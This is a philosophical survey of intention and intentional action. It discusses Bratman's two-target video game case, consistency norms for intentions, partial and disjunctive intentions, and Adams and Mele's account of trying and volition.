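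Bratman's *Intention, Practical Rationality, and Self-Governance* (2009) defends a reason for consistency that is meant to apply on the particular occasion. People have reason to govern their own lives, which requires taking a stand on what to do. Someone who intends to spend this afternoon playing and also intends to spend it writing has taken no clear stand on how to spend it. Bratman concludes that there is *normally* a reason of self-governance to keep one's intentions consistent. This argument fits the video-game player less well. She has taken a clear stand, since she wants a hit on either target and has decided to shoot at both. It is not obvious that she would govern herself any less if she also intended to hit each one.

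Another response on Bratman's list derives the norms for intention from the norms for belief. Grice's theory did this by making belief a part of intention. Such a derivation depends on the requirement that beliefs be consistent, and the preface paradox casts doubt on that requirement. A historian checks every claim in her long book and believes each one, but in the preface she admits that at least one is false, because she knows that people make mistakes. If the book contains 300 independent claims and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only about 5 per cent. Her beliefs, including the one in the preface, cannot all be true, yet she seems more rational than an author who expects no mistakes.

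The paradox weakens Bratman's comparison between intention and belief, but the historian's situation is not very like the player's. Any two of her claims could be true together, and she does not know which one is false, whereas the player knows that hitting target 1 rules out hitting target 2. The player is more like someone who believes that one horse will win a race and also believes that a different horse will win it, which nobody thinks is rational.

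Goldstein (2016), in *A Preface Paradox for Intention*, constructs a version of the paradox for intentions. Susan is going to Europe and wants to see twenty cathedrals. She plans each visit in detail and then finds that she can afford only nineteen tickets. Cathedrals close for special events and transport workers go on strike, so she is quite sure that at least one visit will fall through. She therefore keeps all twenty plans and intends to skip at least one cathedral. If each visit independently has an 85 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that she will have to turn back at the twentieth for lack of money is less than 4 per cent. Goldstein thinks she is perfectly rational, although she cannot do everything she intends.

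Goldstein uses the case against a pair of norms that many philosophers accept. One forbids intending to do something while also intending not to do it. The other, called agglomeration, forbids intending each of two things without intending to do both. Applied repeatedly, agglomeration requires Susan to intend to visit all twenty cathedrals. But she intends to skip one, so she would have contradictory intentions. Goldstein responds by giving up agglomeration.

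Bratman could reply that Susan can intend to visit each cathedral if she can still pay when she gets there. He counts a conditional intention as carried out when its condition turns out to be false, so she could carry out all of these intentions even if she runs out of money and skips the twentieth cathedral. The intentions therefore satisfy strong consistency. On the morning of the third visit, when she still has plenty of money, she can simply intend to go.

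Goldstein doubts that Susan's case carries over to the video game. He finds it plausible that people do not intend each of a small number of incompatible things, but less plausible as the number grows. His own theory explains the difference by treating intentions as coming in degrees, which obey the laws of probability in a rational person. A person intends something outright when the degree is high enough. If two hits exclude each other, the degrees to which the player intends them can add up to at most 1, so if they are equal, neither can be higher than 0.5. If Susan can make at most nineteen of twenty visits, her twenty degrees can add up to at most 19, so each can be as high as 0.95. The threshold for outright intention must be above 0.5, because otherwise a rational person could intend both to do something and not to do it. So Susan can rationally intend each visit, but the player, who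 favours neither target, cannot rationally intend either hit. Someone who gives up strong consistency because of the preface paradox may therefore still have to agree with Bratman about the player.

### Núñez's weaker norm

Núñez proposes a norm for philosophers who think that the player may intend both hits but who still want some rule against conflicting intentions. He compares two rules about a person who intends a certain end:

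- End Consistency: if she believes that achieving a second end would prevent the first, she must not intend the second.
- End-Intention Consistency: if she believes that *intending* a second end would prevent the first, she must not intend the second.

End Consistency applies to ends two at a time, while strong consistency applies to all of a person's intentions and beliefs together. Susan's plans violate strong consistency unless they are conditional, but they satisfy End Consistency because no single visit would prevent any other or stop her from skipping one. The two principles give the same result for the player's two intended hits.

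Philosophers had already made a similar change to the norm that people should intend the means to their ends. In an example from John Broome, you intend to fly to Venice and must wake at six to do so. Your neighbour's donkey brays at six every morning and always wakes you. You don't need to intend to wake at six, because it will happen anyway. Waking is not an action, but Broome uses an example adapted from Frances Kamm to show that the point also holds for actions. A doctor intends to relieve a patient's pain with morphine, knowing that the necessary dose will kill him as a side effect. She also intends to admit a new patient, and believes that she can free a bed only by killing someone. She can be coherent without intending to kill anyone, because she expects to kill the first patient anyway. The norm therefore covers only means that a person believes she must *intend* in order to achieve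 her end. Núñez makes the corresponding change to the norm of consistency.

In his version of the video game, where the first hit ends the game, both targets are hard to hit. The player believes that hitting target 2 would prevent her from hitting target 1, so End Consistency forbids her to intend both hits. But she does not believe that *intending* to hit target 2 would prevent her from hitting target 1, because she may well miss target 2. If she has a 0.25 chance of hitting it, she will probably miss however firmly she intends to hit it. End-Intention Consistency therefore allows her to intend both hits.

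Now suppose that target 1 is easy, and she believes that she would hit it if she intended to. Since a hit ends the game, she also believes that if she intended to hit target 1, she would not hit target 2. Under End-Intention Consistency, she may not intend both. Núñez finds this plausible, because in deciding to hit target 1 she would be deciding not to do something she intends to do. The two versions differ only in her confidence, and in both, hitting one target rules out hitting the other.

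If End-Intention Consistency is the only norm of this kind, the player in the two-target case may rationally intend both hits. The premise that this would be irrational is then false, and a defender of the Simple View can say that the player intends to hit each target and hits target 1 intentionally. The defender can still explain what is wrong with intending both to play basketball and to finish the paper today, because someone who expects to play if he intends to also believes that in that case he will not finish the paper. This reply would remove one objection to the Simple View without giving a positive reason to accept it.

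The weaker norm may allow too much, however. Nora does not believe that intending to live in York would get her the flat there or stop her from getting the one in Leeds. So End-Intention Consistency allows her to intend to live in Leeds and also intend to live in York, although she knows that she will get at most one offer. Bratman would say that this sort of conflict makes intentions useless for planning. A defender of the weaker norm could reply that Nora's only mistake would be to pay the deposits too early, but would then have to explain how she can intend to live in a city without starting to plan for it.

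Núñez argues that someone who rejects End Consistency because of cases like Bratman's can still accept the weaker norm of End-Intention Consistency. Even those who agree with Kolodny could accept that rational people never violate End-Intention Consistency, because, as far as Núñez knows, nobody has described a case in which violating it looks reasonable. He leaves open whether either norm is a genuine requirement.

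A small change to the easy-target game may supply such a case. Suppose the player has a 0.95 chance of hitting target 1 and believes that she will hit it. She can fire the other gun without penalty and without disturbing her aim, so she sensibly shoots at target 2 as well, in case the first shot misses. If she has a 0.25 chance of hitting target 2, this raises her chance of winning from 0.95 to 1 − (0.05 × 0.75), or 0.9625. Suppose she then misses target 1 and hits target 2 through her skill, in just the way she was trying to. By Bratman's criteria she hits target 2 intentionally, so on the Simple View she intended to hit it. But she also intended to hit target 1, and she believed that this intention would lead her to hit it and so prevent her from hitting target 2. The Simple View therefore implies that she violated even the weaker norm.

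People often take precautions against things they believe will not happen, which counts against a defender of the Simple View who says that nobody who fires a backup shot believes the first shot will hit. The defender could instead say that the player's only intention about target 2 was to hit it if she missed target 1. The Simple View would then survive only if this conditional intention counts as an intention to hit target 2.

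## What the player intends, if not to hit the target

If Bratman is right, the player steers a missile into target 1 with great care without intending to hit it. She must still intend something, since he rejects only the claim that people intend exactly what they do intentionally. Bratman traces this claim to an assumption he calls "tight fit". On this assumption, if acting intentionally involves a distinctive attitude beyond desire and belief, that attitude must be in favour of exactly what the person does intentionally.

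Bratman gives up tight fit, the requirement that what a person does intentionally match what she intends, but defends a version of the Single Phenomenon View. On this view, the same kind of state, intention, is present when Nora plans to start her car and when she intentionally starts it. He presents his position as a middle course between theories that explain intentional action by desires and beliefs alone and the Simple View, which ties intention so closely to action that intention no longer fits its role in planning.

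### Three candidates

Bratman lists three things the player might intend:

- to try for each target;
- to hit target 1 if she can, and to hit target 2 if she can;
- just to hit one of the two targets.

Bratman does not choose among them. His *Moore on Intention and Volition*, published ten years later, also leaves the matter open: the player may intend only to hit one target or the other, or she may intend to try to hit target 1. A satisfactory answer has to be something she can intend without violating strong consistency, and it has to explain why each of her hands follows its own target.

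An intention to hit one of the two targets is consistent, and it explains why she is content to stop after hitting either. But it does not explain why she aims at each target separately. The shooter with one gun and two targets close together has the same intention, and he fires a single shot at the pair. Someone who ignored the second machine and aimed only at target 1 could also have it.

The conditional intentions explain the player's aiming better, since each concerns a particular target. But Bratman's player knows that she can hit each target, though not both. If "if I can" uses "can" in that sense, both conditions hold from the start, and she could carry out both intentions only by hitting both targets. The intentions are consistent only if "if I can" means "if I still can, as things turn out", which includes "unless I hit the other one first". Then, once her other missile hits target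 2, the condition on hitting target 1 is false, so by Bratman's definition she has still carried out that intention.

An intention to try for each target passes both tests more simply. The two attempts are compatible, because the player makes both, and each has its own target. However, this intention leaves out her aim of hitting a target, since someone who intended only to try would have done all she intended even if both shots missed. The most plausible description therefore combines two of Bratman's candidates. The player intends to hit one of the targets, and to do so by trying for each.

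### Motivational potential and the four conditions

Bratman still needs to connect what the player intends with what she does intentionally, so he introduces the term "motivational potential". Doing A is in the motivational potential of an intention if, given the person's desires and beliefs, she could do A intentionally while carrying out that intention. This always includes what she intends, but it can include other things too. The player and the shooter with one gun may both intend to hit one of the two targets. Hitting target 1 is in the motivational potential of the player's intention but not of the shooter's, because only the player can single out target 1.

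Bratman admits that this does not explain why she hits target 1 intentionally. He defined motivational potential in terms of what a person could do intentionally, so using it to explain why her hit was intentional would be circular. He calls the notion a "theoretical placeholder", one that marks a fact a full theory will have to explain. Also, not everything that happens while someone carries out an intention is intentional. Speaks notes that Bratman's theory needs a further condition to exclude "sub-intentional" acts, which might include the player's tapping her foot as she steers.

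Bratman offers a rough example of what could replace the placeholder. A person does A intentionally if:

1. she wants to do A and for that reason intends to try to do A;
2. she does A in the course of carrying out her intention to try;
3. she does A in the way she was trying to do it;
4. the facts in conditions 2 and 3 depend, in an appropriate way, on her relevant skills.

The player meets condition 1 because she wants to hit target 1 and earn the reward, and intends to try for that reason. Someone who aims at a target only so that the missile will land several inches to its right does not meet the condition. Condition 1 also favours one of Bratman's three candidates. If the player intended only to hit one of the two targets, she would have no intention to try for target 1, and the other conditions would have nothing to apply to.

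She also hits target 1 while carrying out her intention to try, as condition 2 requires. She would fail this condition if she gave up, reached for her coat and knocked the controls so that the missile flew into the target. Condition 3 excludes accidental hits during the attempt. She was trying to guide the missile straight in by watching the target. If the missile had veered away and bounced off the edge of the screen into the target, she would not have hit it in the way she was trying to.

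Condition 4 holds because her corrections steer the missile into the target. It requires that the hit depend on her skill "in an appropriate way". Suppose the arcade owner admires her steering so much that he secretly takes over the controls and guides the missile along the path she is attempting. The hit still depends on her skill, since he would not have taken over if she had been clumsy, but the dependence is of the wrong kind. Bratman does not say what makes the dependence appropriate. The same problem of causal deviance arises for the strong form of the Simple View, so it gives neither side an advantage.

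None of the four conditions requires the player to intend to hit target 1. Bratman offers them as sufficient but not necessary for intentional action. He expects other sets of conditions to cover foreseen side effects, such as wearing down one's sneakers in a marathon, and the routine parts of a skilled act, such as a jump shot.

He is less sure about spontaneous acts. If someone unexpectedly throws you a ball and you catch it, you seem to catch it intentionally, but it is not obvious that you intended anything. In 1984 he wondered whether a general intention to protect oneself from flying objects might be enough. Bratman later suggested that such a catch may be voluntary and goal-directed but neither intentional nor unintentional. If the catch is intentional but involves no intention, the Single Phenomenon View holds only for the central cases of intentional action.

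### What guides each hand

A defender of the Simple View can still ask which of the player's attitudes is directed at target 1 in particular. One answer is a volition, or act of will. Bratman sees no reason to think that volitions have to be strongly consistent, so the player could have a volition to hit each target. The player's case shows only that a volition to hit target 1 cannot be the same as a proximal intention to hit it.

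Volition might then be one part of intention, and the state that planning and acting share. Bratman objects that nobody has a good account of the other part. If it is a belief about success, the problems with the belief requirement and its weaker version return. If it is a disposition to keep the volition consistent with one's plans, it is arbitrary that a person has this disposition toward some volitions and not others. Bratman does not rule out volitions that are entirely separate from intentions.

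In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman says that the player's actions are directed by a "guiding desire" to hit target 1, which she endeavours to do. A guiding desire can control her hand and lead her to look for means, much as an intention would, but it does not have to be strongly consistent with her other guiding desires. This answers McCann's complaint that some other state must give the player her objective. It also fits Bratman's view that desires and beliefs may be enough to explain the purposive behaviour of creatures that do not plan, perhaps including cats. He bases his case for intention as a separate state on planning.

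Even if a desire can steer the missile, the player's intention to try for both targets settles, before the first shot, whether she will play one machine or two. She could have spent an hour wanting to hit each target without deciding this.

### Holton's partial intentions

Richard Holton proposes that the player has a partial intention to hit each target, which is like an ordinary intention but subject to a weaker demand for consistency. He developed the idea in *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008). Holton explains in his online *Bibliography* that partial intention is related to ordinary, or "all-out", intention much as partial belief is related to all-out belief. A person who partially believes that it will rain treats both rain and a dry day as live possibilities. An intention is partial if it is one of at least two alternative intentions the person has for achieving the same end.

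In one of Holton's examples, a fallen tree blocks a driveway. The owner plans to lever it away with a crowbar. If that fails, he will cut it up with a chainsaw, then try dragging it with his car, and finally call an expensive removal firm. On Holton's account, he partially intends to move the tree in each of these ways. Likewise, the player partially intends to hit each of the two targets. As Ferrero (2016) explains in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, Holton does not require partial intentions to be strongly consistent. He requires at most that a person have a partial belief that she will succeed, or at least not fully believe that she will fail. The player can meet this condition for each target.

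Partial intentions would also suggest a revised Simple View, on which a person who does A intentionally must at least *partially* intend to do A. The player would partially intend to hit each target without being irrational, so the two-target case would not refute the revised view. But strong consistency would no longer apply to every state the view counts as an intention.

Ginet, in a review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, argues that ordinary intentions can replace partial ones if we describe their contents properly. The owner of the tree intends to lever it away with a crowbar, to cut it up if that fails, and so on. If the crowbar works, the conditions for the remaining steps aren't met, so nothing in his plan conflicts.

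Holton replies that attempts made at the same time cannot depend on each other's failure, and the player launches both missiles without waiting for one to miss. Ginet answers with the example of double doors that open only one way. Someone who doesn't know which way pushes one door with his left hand while pulling the other with his right. Ginet suggests that he intends to push and to pull, and by one of these actions to open the doors. Similarly, the player can intend to steer a missile towards each target and, by one of these actions, to hit a target. This is close to the combined description above and involves no new kind of attitude.

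Another of Holton's cases is a harder test. A man will lose his borrowing privileges unless he returns or renews his overdue library books by the end of the day. He plans to drop them off on his way home, but he knows that he may forget and cycle past. He could then renew them online if he had his laptop, so he packs both the books and the laptop. In *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, Archer argues that a good account must explain why it is rational for him to have both plans and why, as long as he has them, it would be irrational to leave either the books or the laptop behind.

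Two all-out intentions, one to return the books and one to renew them, would explain why he packs the laptop, but they would be inconsistent. A single intention to return *or* renew the books is consistent but doesn't explain the packing, since he could fulfil it by returning the books, which doesn't require the laptop. Archer thinks an intention to renew the books if he doesn't return them also fails to explain the packing. "If I don't return them, I renew them" is logically equivalent to "I return them or I renew them", and returning the books is enough to make both true.

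This last criticism seems too quick. A person who intends to put up an umbrella if it rains has to take one with her when she thinks it might rain, even though a dry day would also make the conditional true. Ginet similarly thinks that, in the library books case, the man's preparations for forgetting show that the conditional is part of his plan. Archer's equivalence is a good reason not to treat a conditional intention as merely an intention to make an "or" statement true.

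Ferrero makes a similar distinction between two kinds of disjunctive intention. Someone who wants one of two cookies and doesn't care which can intend to take one or the other. But a traveller who has narrowed his summer plans to a conference in Italy or a festival in Austria, and expects to learn later which is better, has to keep both trips possible, which may mean booking flights for both. Ferrero calls his intention "pro-tempore disjunctive" because he intends to pursue both options until he can tell which is better or can no longer pursue both.

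The player's intention has features of both kinds. Like the person choosing a cookie, she does not care which target she hits, but like the traveller, she pursues both options for as long as she can. Unlike the traveller, she never expects to have to choose between them, because the first hit or a shutdown will end both games.

Holton objects that a disjunctive intention cannot explain particular steps, such as the owner's phone call to the tree company. Ferrero replies that it can when combined with the owner's belief that he must phone to get the company to come. He adds that a partial intention explains less. The owner may be phoning now because he will be busy later borrowing a saw, and his partial intention to have the company move the tree does not involve the saw. Similarly, the player's larger plan to play both games explains why she glances away from target 1 when the other missile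 begins to stray, but a partial intention to hit target 1 does not explain this by itself.

Archer also doubts that Holton has defined a new attitude. Holton calls an intention partial because the person has alternatives, but this describes the sort of situation that partial intentions were supposed to explain. Some philosophers similarly use partial belief to explain the preface paradox, but nobody defines partial belief as being in the position of the historian with her preface. Archer concludes that Holton has not yet given an account of partial intentions, and that ordinary intentions are enough for his examples.

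### Whether an intention to try is strong enough

Archer's own solution resembles Bratman's. The man with the library books intends to keep his borrowing privileges and to *try* to do so in each of two ways. Holton had rejected this description, arguing that the library is not under siege and that the man has not even tried to return the books if he gets home with them still in his bag. Archer replies that a bad memory can be as real an obstacle as a siege, and that people can intend to try without ever trying. Nora, for example, intended to start her car, but her friend cancelled lunch and she never tried.

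A more serious worry is that an intention to try may be too weak. Archer, in *Trying Cognitivism*, defends Grice and Harman's belief requirement. Its defenders usually say that a person who doubts she will succeed intends only to try. John Brunero objects with the case of a man who wants to lift a heavy log off his porch and is unsure whether he can. The man believes he will lift it only if he intends to bend his knees, so he seems irrational if he does not intend to bend them. But he may think he can *try* to lift the log without bending his knees, since he tried that way last time and failed. So if he intends only to try, it is unclear what he is doing wrong.

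Archer answers with a stricter account of trying, based on Jennifer Hornsby's idea that to try to do something is to do what one can to do it. On this account, a person is trying to do something only if she does everything she believes is necessary for it and correctly believes is entirely up to her. If a bidder has $500 but stops at $350 while the price of a vase keeps rising, she has stopped trying to buy it. If the man knows he must bend his knees to lift the log, and could bend them, he is not really trying to lift it if he keeps them straight. By the belief requirement, someone who intends to try must believe she will do everything of this kind. The player can believe this about both targets, since she is confident she will steer both missiles as well as she can.

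Archer uses "intending" as a technical term, narrower than the everyday word, much as biologists use "insect" in a narrower sense that excludes spiders. In the everyday sense, the man does intend to lift the log. A defender of the Simple View could therefore say that Archer's account concerns a different notion of intention from theirs.

Taken strictly, the account also has a problem with the two-target case. The player knows that she can hit target 1 only if she does not hit target 2, and not hitting target 2 is up to her, because she can let go of the second set of controls. If she hits target 2, she has failed to do something that was necessary for hitting target 1 and was up to her. The account would then imply that she was not trying to hit target 1, although she steered both missiles with equal care. Archer could avoid this result by limiting the requirement to positive steps, such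 as steering and watching the target, and excluding steps that merely stop a rival attempt.

Bratman's answer also needs some such limit. On Archer's account, an intention to try requires the same means as an intention to succeed. If it also excluded the same rivals, the player could not rationally have two such intentions, and replacing "hit" with "try to hit" would not help.

### How the two intentions differ in practice

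While the missiles are in the air, the player's movements would be the same whether the intention was to hit target 1 or to try to hit it. Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get", and Bratman grants that trying is an even clearer sign of intending. He looks for the difference in how an intention affects a person's other intentions.

People who notice that their intentions conflict generally try to revise them. If the player intended to hit each target, we would expect her to feel some pressure to drop one of those intentions when she learned that the machines were linked, but she carries on untroubled. McCann could treat her as an exception, but Bratman's description has the advantage of not needing one. This argument does not depend on judging whether she is rational.

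The difference between intending to hit a target and intending to try for it is easier to see before the game begins. Suppose on Monday the player plans to visit the arcade on Friday. If she intends to hit target 1, she has reason to practise with the hand she will use for that game and no reason to prepare for the other. If she intends to try for each target, she should practise with both hands. Either intention would keep her from arranging to be elsewhere on Friday, but only the intention to hit target 1 would count against a plan to hit target 2.

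The two intentions also differ after a miss. Bratman observes in his discussion of Moore that someone who intends to take a cab at six and misses the first one will normally look for another. Suppose both of the player's shots miss and the machines give her a second round. If she intended to hit target 1, her intention is still unfulfilled and gives her a reason to fire at it again. If she intended only to make one attempt at each target, she has done what she intended and can stop. She would presumably play again, but this does not show that she intended to hit target 1, because her intention to hit one of the two targets would also be unfulfilled.

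We learn more about what the player intends when she hits target 2. If she had intended to hit target 1, that intention would have failed even though she won the prize. But she has no reason to regret missing target 1, as we would expect if she intended to hit one of the targets by trying for each. A defender of the Simple View can reply that people readily give up an intention once they have what they wanted from it, and that she could not have been trying to hit target 1 without intending to hit it up to that moment.

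## Trying as the carrying out of an intention: Adams and Mele's account

Both sides in this dispute say that the player tries to hit target 1, but they disagree about what she intends while she is trying, so it would help to know what trying is. Frederick Adams, who defends the Simple View, and Alfred Mele, who rejects it, developed an account of trying in *The Intention/Volition Debate*, where their main question was about willing, or volition. They asked whether people *will* to do things as well as intending, trying and doing them, and if so, whether willing is distinct from intending and trying. They concluded that it is not, because intention, trying and "information feedback" can together do the main jobs that philosophers had given to volition.

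### The work of the will

In *Intention and Volition*, Zhu (2004) traces volitional theories of action back at least to Aquinas. These theories lost much of their popularity in the twentieth century, when Gilbert Ryle attacked them, but have gained new supporters since the 1970s. Ryle's best-known objection was a regress. Suppose an action is voluntary because a volition causes it. If that volition is also voluntary, it seems to need a further volition to cause it, and so on without end. If it is not, it is hard to see how it could make the action voluntary.

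Philosophers used volitions to explain several things, including the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. If a doctor lifts Benny's arm, Benny has not raised it. A volitionist says that when Benny does raise it, he wills it to go up. A proximal intention can explain the same difference. When Benny raises his arm, it goes up because he intends to raise it now, which is not why it goes up when the doctor lifts it.

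Philosophers also used volitions to explain how people control their bodies. John Locke thought the mind can start, continue or stop a movement by a thought that commands it. On Adams and Mele's account, a proximal intention starts the movement and keeps it going, while the person uses feedback to judge when to correct it and when to stop.

Another job was to give explanations of how people do things an end point. A person turns on a light by flipping a switch, and flips the switch by moving a finger. If she also had to do something else to move her finger, we could ask how she did that. Volitionists often end the series with an act of will, but it can just as well end with moving the finger. A proximal intention causes the finger to move, but having an intention is not something she has to do first. This also avoids Ryle's regress, which arises only if the cause of a voluntary action must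 itself be a voluntary action.

Adams, Mele and Bratman treat intentions as executive states, which represent an action and bring it about. Lumer (2011), in *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions*, objects that such accounts leave out what mattered most in the tradition of Aristotle, Leibniz and Kant, for whom the will also expressed what a person wants on the whole, usually after deliberation. He imagines creatures bred to serve, who form such a state whenever a master gives an order, whatever they want themselves. He denies that these states are intentions, because the creatures' own preferences play no part in them.

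Mele's theory links the two functions causally, since judging that an action would be best normally leads people to form an intention to do it. Lumer replies that the intention would then be superfluous, because the judgement could control the body directly. This seems wrong when there is no best option. Nora thought the car and the train equally good ways to reach her sister's, so no judgement that one was better could have led her to take the car. She needed to settle on one of them, and she did so by forming an intention.

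### From intention to movement

Adams and Mele (1989), in *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, based their account on a model from cybernetics, the study of systems that control themselves through feedback. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting, and turns the heating on or off according to the difference. When a person acts, her intention provides the setting, because it represents what she is to do. Her senses provide the measurement, and she adjusts her movements when it does not match the intention.

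When Benny raises his arm in the ordinary way, the process runs as follows:

1. Benny forms an intention to raise his arm now.
2. The intention sets off events in his brain that send signals to his muscles.
3. The muscles contract and the arm starts to rise. The intention persists and sustains the movement.
4. Benny sees and feels where the arm is, and corrects it if it drifts.
5. The attempt ends when he notices that the arm is up and stops, or when he gives up or something prevents him from going on.

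On this account, Benny is already trying at step 2, before any muscle has contracted. He is not yet trying if he has only a distal intention. Adams and Mele say that if he intends today to raise his arm at noon tomorrow, that intention could cause him to try to raise it *now* only through a deviant causal chain.

It is less clear whether the intention is part of the attempt or only its cause. In *Trying, Desire, And Desiring to Try*, Adams (1994) holds a "component" view, on which an attempt consists of certain components and one component's causing another. Benny's attempt includes step 1 if the intention is one of the components, but begins with step 2 if the attempt consists only of what the intention causes. Either way, an intention without such effects is not yet an attempt.

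An intention can also have effects that are not part of any attempt. In one of Adams and Mele's cases, Dave intends to rise, and a mind-reader he knows nothing about detects the intention and has a thought as a result. That thought is not part of Dave's trying to rise. It would be different if he had formed the intention partly to give the mind-reader the thought. Adams adds that an intention can make a person aware of having it, and this awareness is not an attempt to do anything.

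Adams appeals to a person's motivation to explain what makes something part of one attempt rather than another. He imagines a smoker who throws out a pack of cigarettes, who may be trying to quit or may be changing brands in protest against the manufacturer. His movements could be the same in both cases. Throwing out the pack is part of an attempt to quit only if he does it because he wants to quit. *Trying the Impossible* (Ludwig 1995) reports Adams's worry that, without some such connection, a person could try to fly across the Atlantic merely by typing an abstract.

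Feedback is a separate member of the triad because intentions do not supply it. Adams and Mele say that we monitor the body through perception. They distinguish this incoming information from another kind of feedback, an internal copy of the command sent to the muscles. They criticise Searle's theory for including nothing that serves as sensory monitoring. His "intention in action" could start a movement, but without such monitoring the person could not correct it along the way. Attempts that involve no bodily movement also have feedback. In Adams's example, a person trying to remember a phone number can tell by introspection whether it has come back to her.

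A person can also go on trying after she has succeeded, if she does not realise that she has. Adams and Mele think such cases cause no difficulty for their account. If Nora's engine is so quiet that she cannot tell it has started, she may keep pressing the button. Her intention is still active because she has received no feedback that the engine is running.

### The arm that does not move

The strongest support for volitions came from attempts in which the body does not move. Adams and Mele discuss a patient whom the psychologist William James described in *The Principles of Psychology*. In the version philosophers usually tell, a blindfolded man has no feeling in one arm, and someone has fastened it down without his knowledge. The experimenter asks him to raise it above his head. He believes he has done so, and is astonished when the blindfold comes off and he sees the arm still on the table.

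Surely he tried to raise his arm. People who have recently lost a limb, or the use of one, also insist that they at least tried to move it when they learn that it did not move. *Trying and Mental Causation* sets out the volitionist argument from such cases. Because the attempt had no effect on the body, it appears to be action in its purest form, an event of willing. An ordinary action then seems to consist of the same inner event plus a movement.

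Adams and Mele can agree that the man tried to raise his arm, and they need no act of will to explain it. He formed a proximal intention to raise the arm, and it set off the usual events in his brain. If a strap held the arm down, his muscles may have contracted. If he was paralysed, the process stopped earlier. In both cases he began an attempt that failed. He did not know that it had failed because he could neither see nor feel the arm, so he got no feedback. His brain's internal copy of the command to move may also have contributed to his confidence that the arm had moved.

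Even if some failed attempts take place entirely in the brain, successful ones need not. If two people set out to walk to the station and a flood stops one of them halfway, the other's walk is the same up to that point but continues. In *Let me go and try*, Ludwig describes Adams and Mele as treating trying in this way, as a process that sometimes extends to the movements of the body, and perhaps beyond. When an attempt succeeds, it is the action the person was trying to perform. So Benny's trying to raise his arm and his raising it are one process, which was cut short in the other man.

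Other explanations of the unmoved arm place trying elsewhere. Timothy Cleveland argues in *Acting, Willing and Trying* that trying is ordinary bodily movement even here. On his view, the man makes some movement and intends *of that movement* that it be a raising of his arm. This is plausible if his shoulder tenses, but harder to accept if nothing moves at all. Ludwig takes trying to raise one's arm to be doing something with the intention of raising it, and he counts forming an intention in action as doing something. On this view, the paralysed man tries to raise his arm simply by forming the intention.

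Both accounts of the paralysed man can be tested against the more familiar case in Samuel Asarnow's *On Not Getting Out of Bed*, in which a person intends to get up now and is able to, but stays where he is. Like the paralysed man, he has a proximal intention and does not move, but it would be odd to say that he tried to get up and failed. Adams and Mele can explain the difference by saying that his intention has not yet set off the events that normally lead to movement. Ludwig would have to say that he has not formed an intention *in action*, even though he intends to get up now.

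A volitionist may take the man in bed to show that intention isn't enough for action, and that he needs an act of will to get up. James disagreed. He thought that on a cold morning, the thought of the cold blocks the movement, and when that thought fades, the person finds that he has got up. James attributed any feeling of an extra push to the release of the block. If James is right, the man in bed will get up without an act of will once the obstacle is removed.

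### Rival accounts of trying

Brian O'Shaughnessy called trying the mental "pineal gland", after the organ where Descartes thought mind and body meet. In an early paper he identified trying with willing and treated it as one part of a bodily action such as raising an arm. Jennifer Hornsby also takes tryings to be internal events. Pietroski, in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, argues for a similar view partly from the grammar of sentences about action. He holds that typical actions are tryings, which are events that typically *cause* bodily movements. On such views, strictly speaking, Benny has finished acting by the time his arm goes up. Adams and Mele's view is closer to how people ordinarily talk, since we can watch Benny raise his arm.

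Hugh McCann and Carl Ginet defend volitions more directly. According to Ginet, when a person voluntarily moves a limb, a mental action called a volition causes the limb to exert force. People are most aware of the volition when they have to concentrate on a movement. Ginet requires the volition to act through a standing mechanism that reliably matches the force to it, so a volition that produced the right movement by a fluke would not count. Adams and Mele answer that if this requirement works, one can state it equally well for proximal intentions.

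Ginet also claims that a person could voluntarily exert force spontaneously, without any distinct state of desiring or intending even to try. Volition would then explain something that intention could not. But a person can lack a plan to act and still have a proximal intention. People who wave to each other without having thought about it beforehand, for example, may still intend to wave as they do it. Ginet needs an example of an action that clearly involves a volition to move and clearly involves no intention to move, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell that the volition was present and the intention was not.

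Other philosophers object that all these accounts count far too many actions as trying. Wittgenstein remarked that when he raises his arm he does not usually *try* to raise it. *Are you trying?* (2016) cites Robert Audi as a more recent defender of this position. Audi allows that people may try when they meet resistance, but denies that they need to try in ordinary situations. On this view, Benny tries if his arm is numb or someone is holding it, but not when he reaches for the shampoo.

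Hornsby and O'Shaughnessy argue against this with an example. Suppose a nurse has good but mistaken reasons for thinking that Benny's arm is paralysed. She says that he will at least try to raise it, and he raises it with ease. She was wrong about the paralysis but seems to have been right that he would try. Since her doubts made no difference to what Benny did, he must also try when nobody doubts that he can raise it. Paul Grice explained why it still sounds strange to say so. The statement that Benny tried to raise his arm suggests that he might have failed, so it is misleading when everyone knows he could do it easily, but it may still be true.

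Severin Schroeder finds neither argument convincing. He thinks it is part of the meaning of "trying" that a speaker who describes someone as trying leaves room for failure. Whether there is room for failure depends on what the speaker knows, so the nurse could correctly speak of an attempt, but someone who knew that Benny's arm was healthy could not. For Schroeder, asking whether an action in itself involves trying is like asking whether it is in itself unexpected. An action can surprise one person and not another, and there is no further fact about whether it was *really* surprising.

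If Schroeder is right, Adams and Mele's account describes something other than what people ordinarily mean by "trying". But it could still answer the volitionist, since an intention would still set Benny's arm moving and feedback would still guide it, whatever we call the process. Schroeder's objection also does not affect the two-target case, because the games are difficult and the player might well miss.

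It does affect one argument for the Simple View, which has two steps:

1. Whoever does A intentionally tries to do A.
2. Whoever tries to do A intends to do A.

Together, the two steps entail the Simple View. The first step, which Adams states in his 1994 article, is that every intentional doing requires a trying. Schroeder rejects this step. He denies that there is any trying in easy, confident action, but hardly anyone denies that the person intends what she does in those cases. The second step matters more for the player's case, and whether it is true depends on *which* intention an attempt must carry out.

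### Which intention guides each missile

Adams and Mele hold that a proximal intention starts, sustains and guides an attempt. In the two-target case the player apparently makes two attempts, so we can ask what intention plays this role in each.

The control model seems at first to favour the Simple View. Suppose missile 1 is 8 centimetres left of its proper course and the player halves the error with each glance, to 4 centimetres, then 2, then 1. To make these corrections, she must compare the missile's position with a goal concerning target 1. With her other hand, she makes separate corrections with respect to target 2. If intentions supply the goals, she seems to have an intention about each target.

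But those intentions could be to keep missile 1 heading for target 1 and to keep missile 2 heading for target 2, rather than to *hit* the targets. The player can do both, at least until one of the missiles arrives, so these intentions do not violate strong consistency. Each would give one hand a goal to steer by, and she would make the same corrections as if she intended to hit the targets. The control model requires a goal for each hand, but that goal could be either a hit or only a course that would lead to one.

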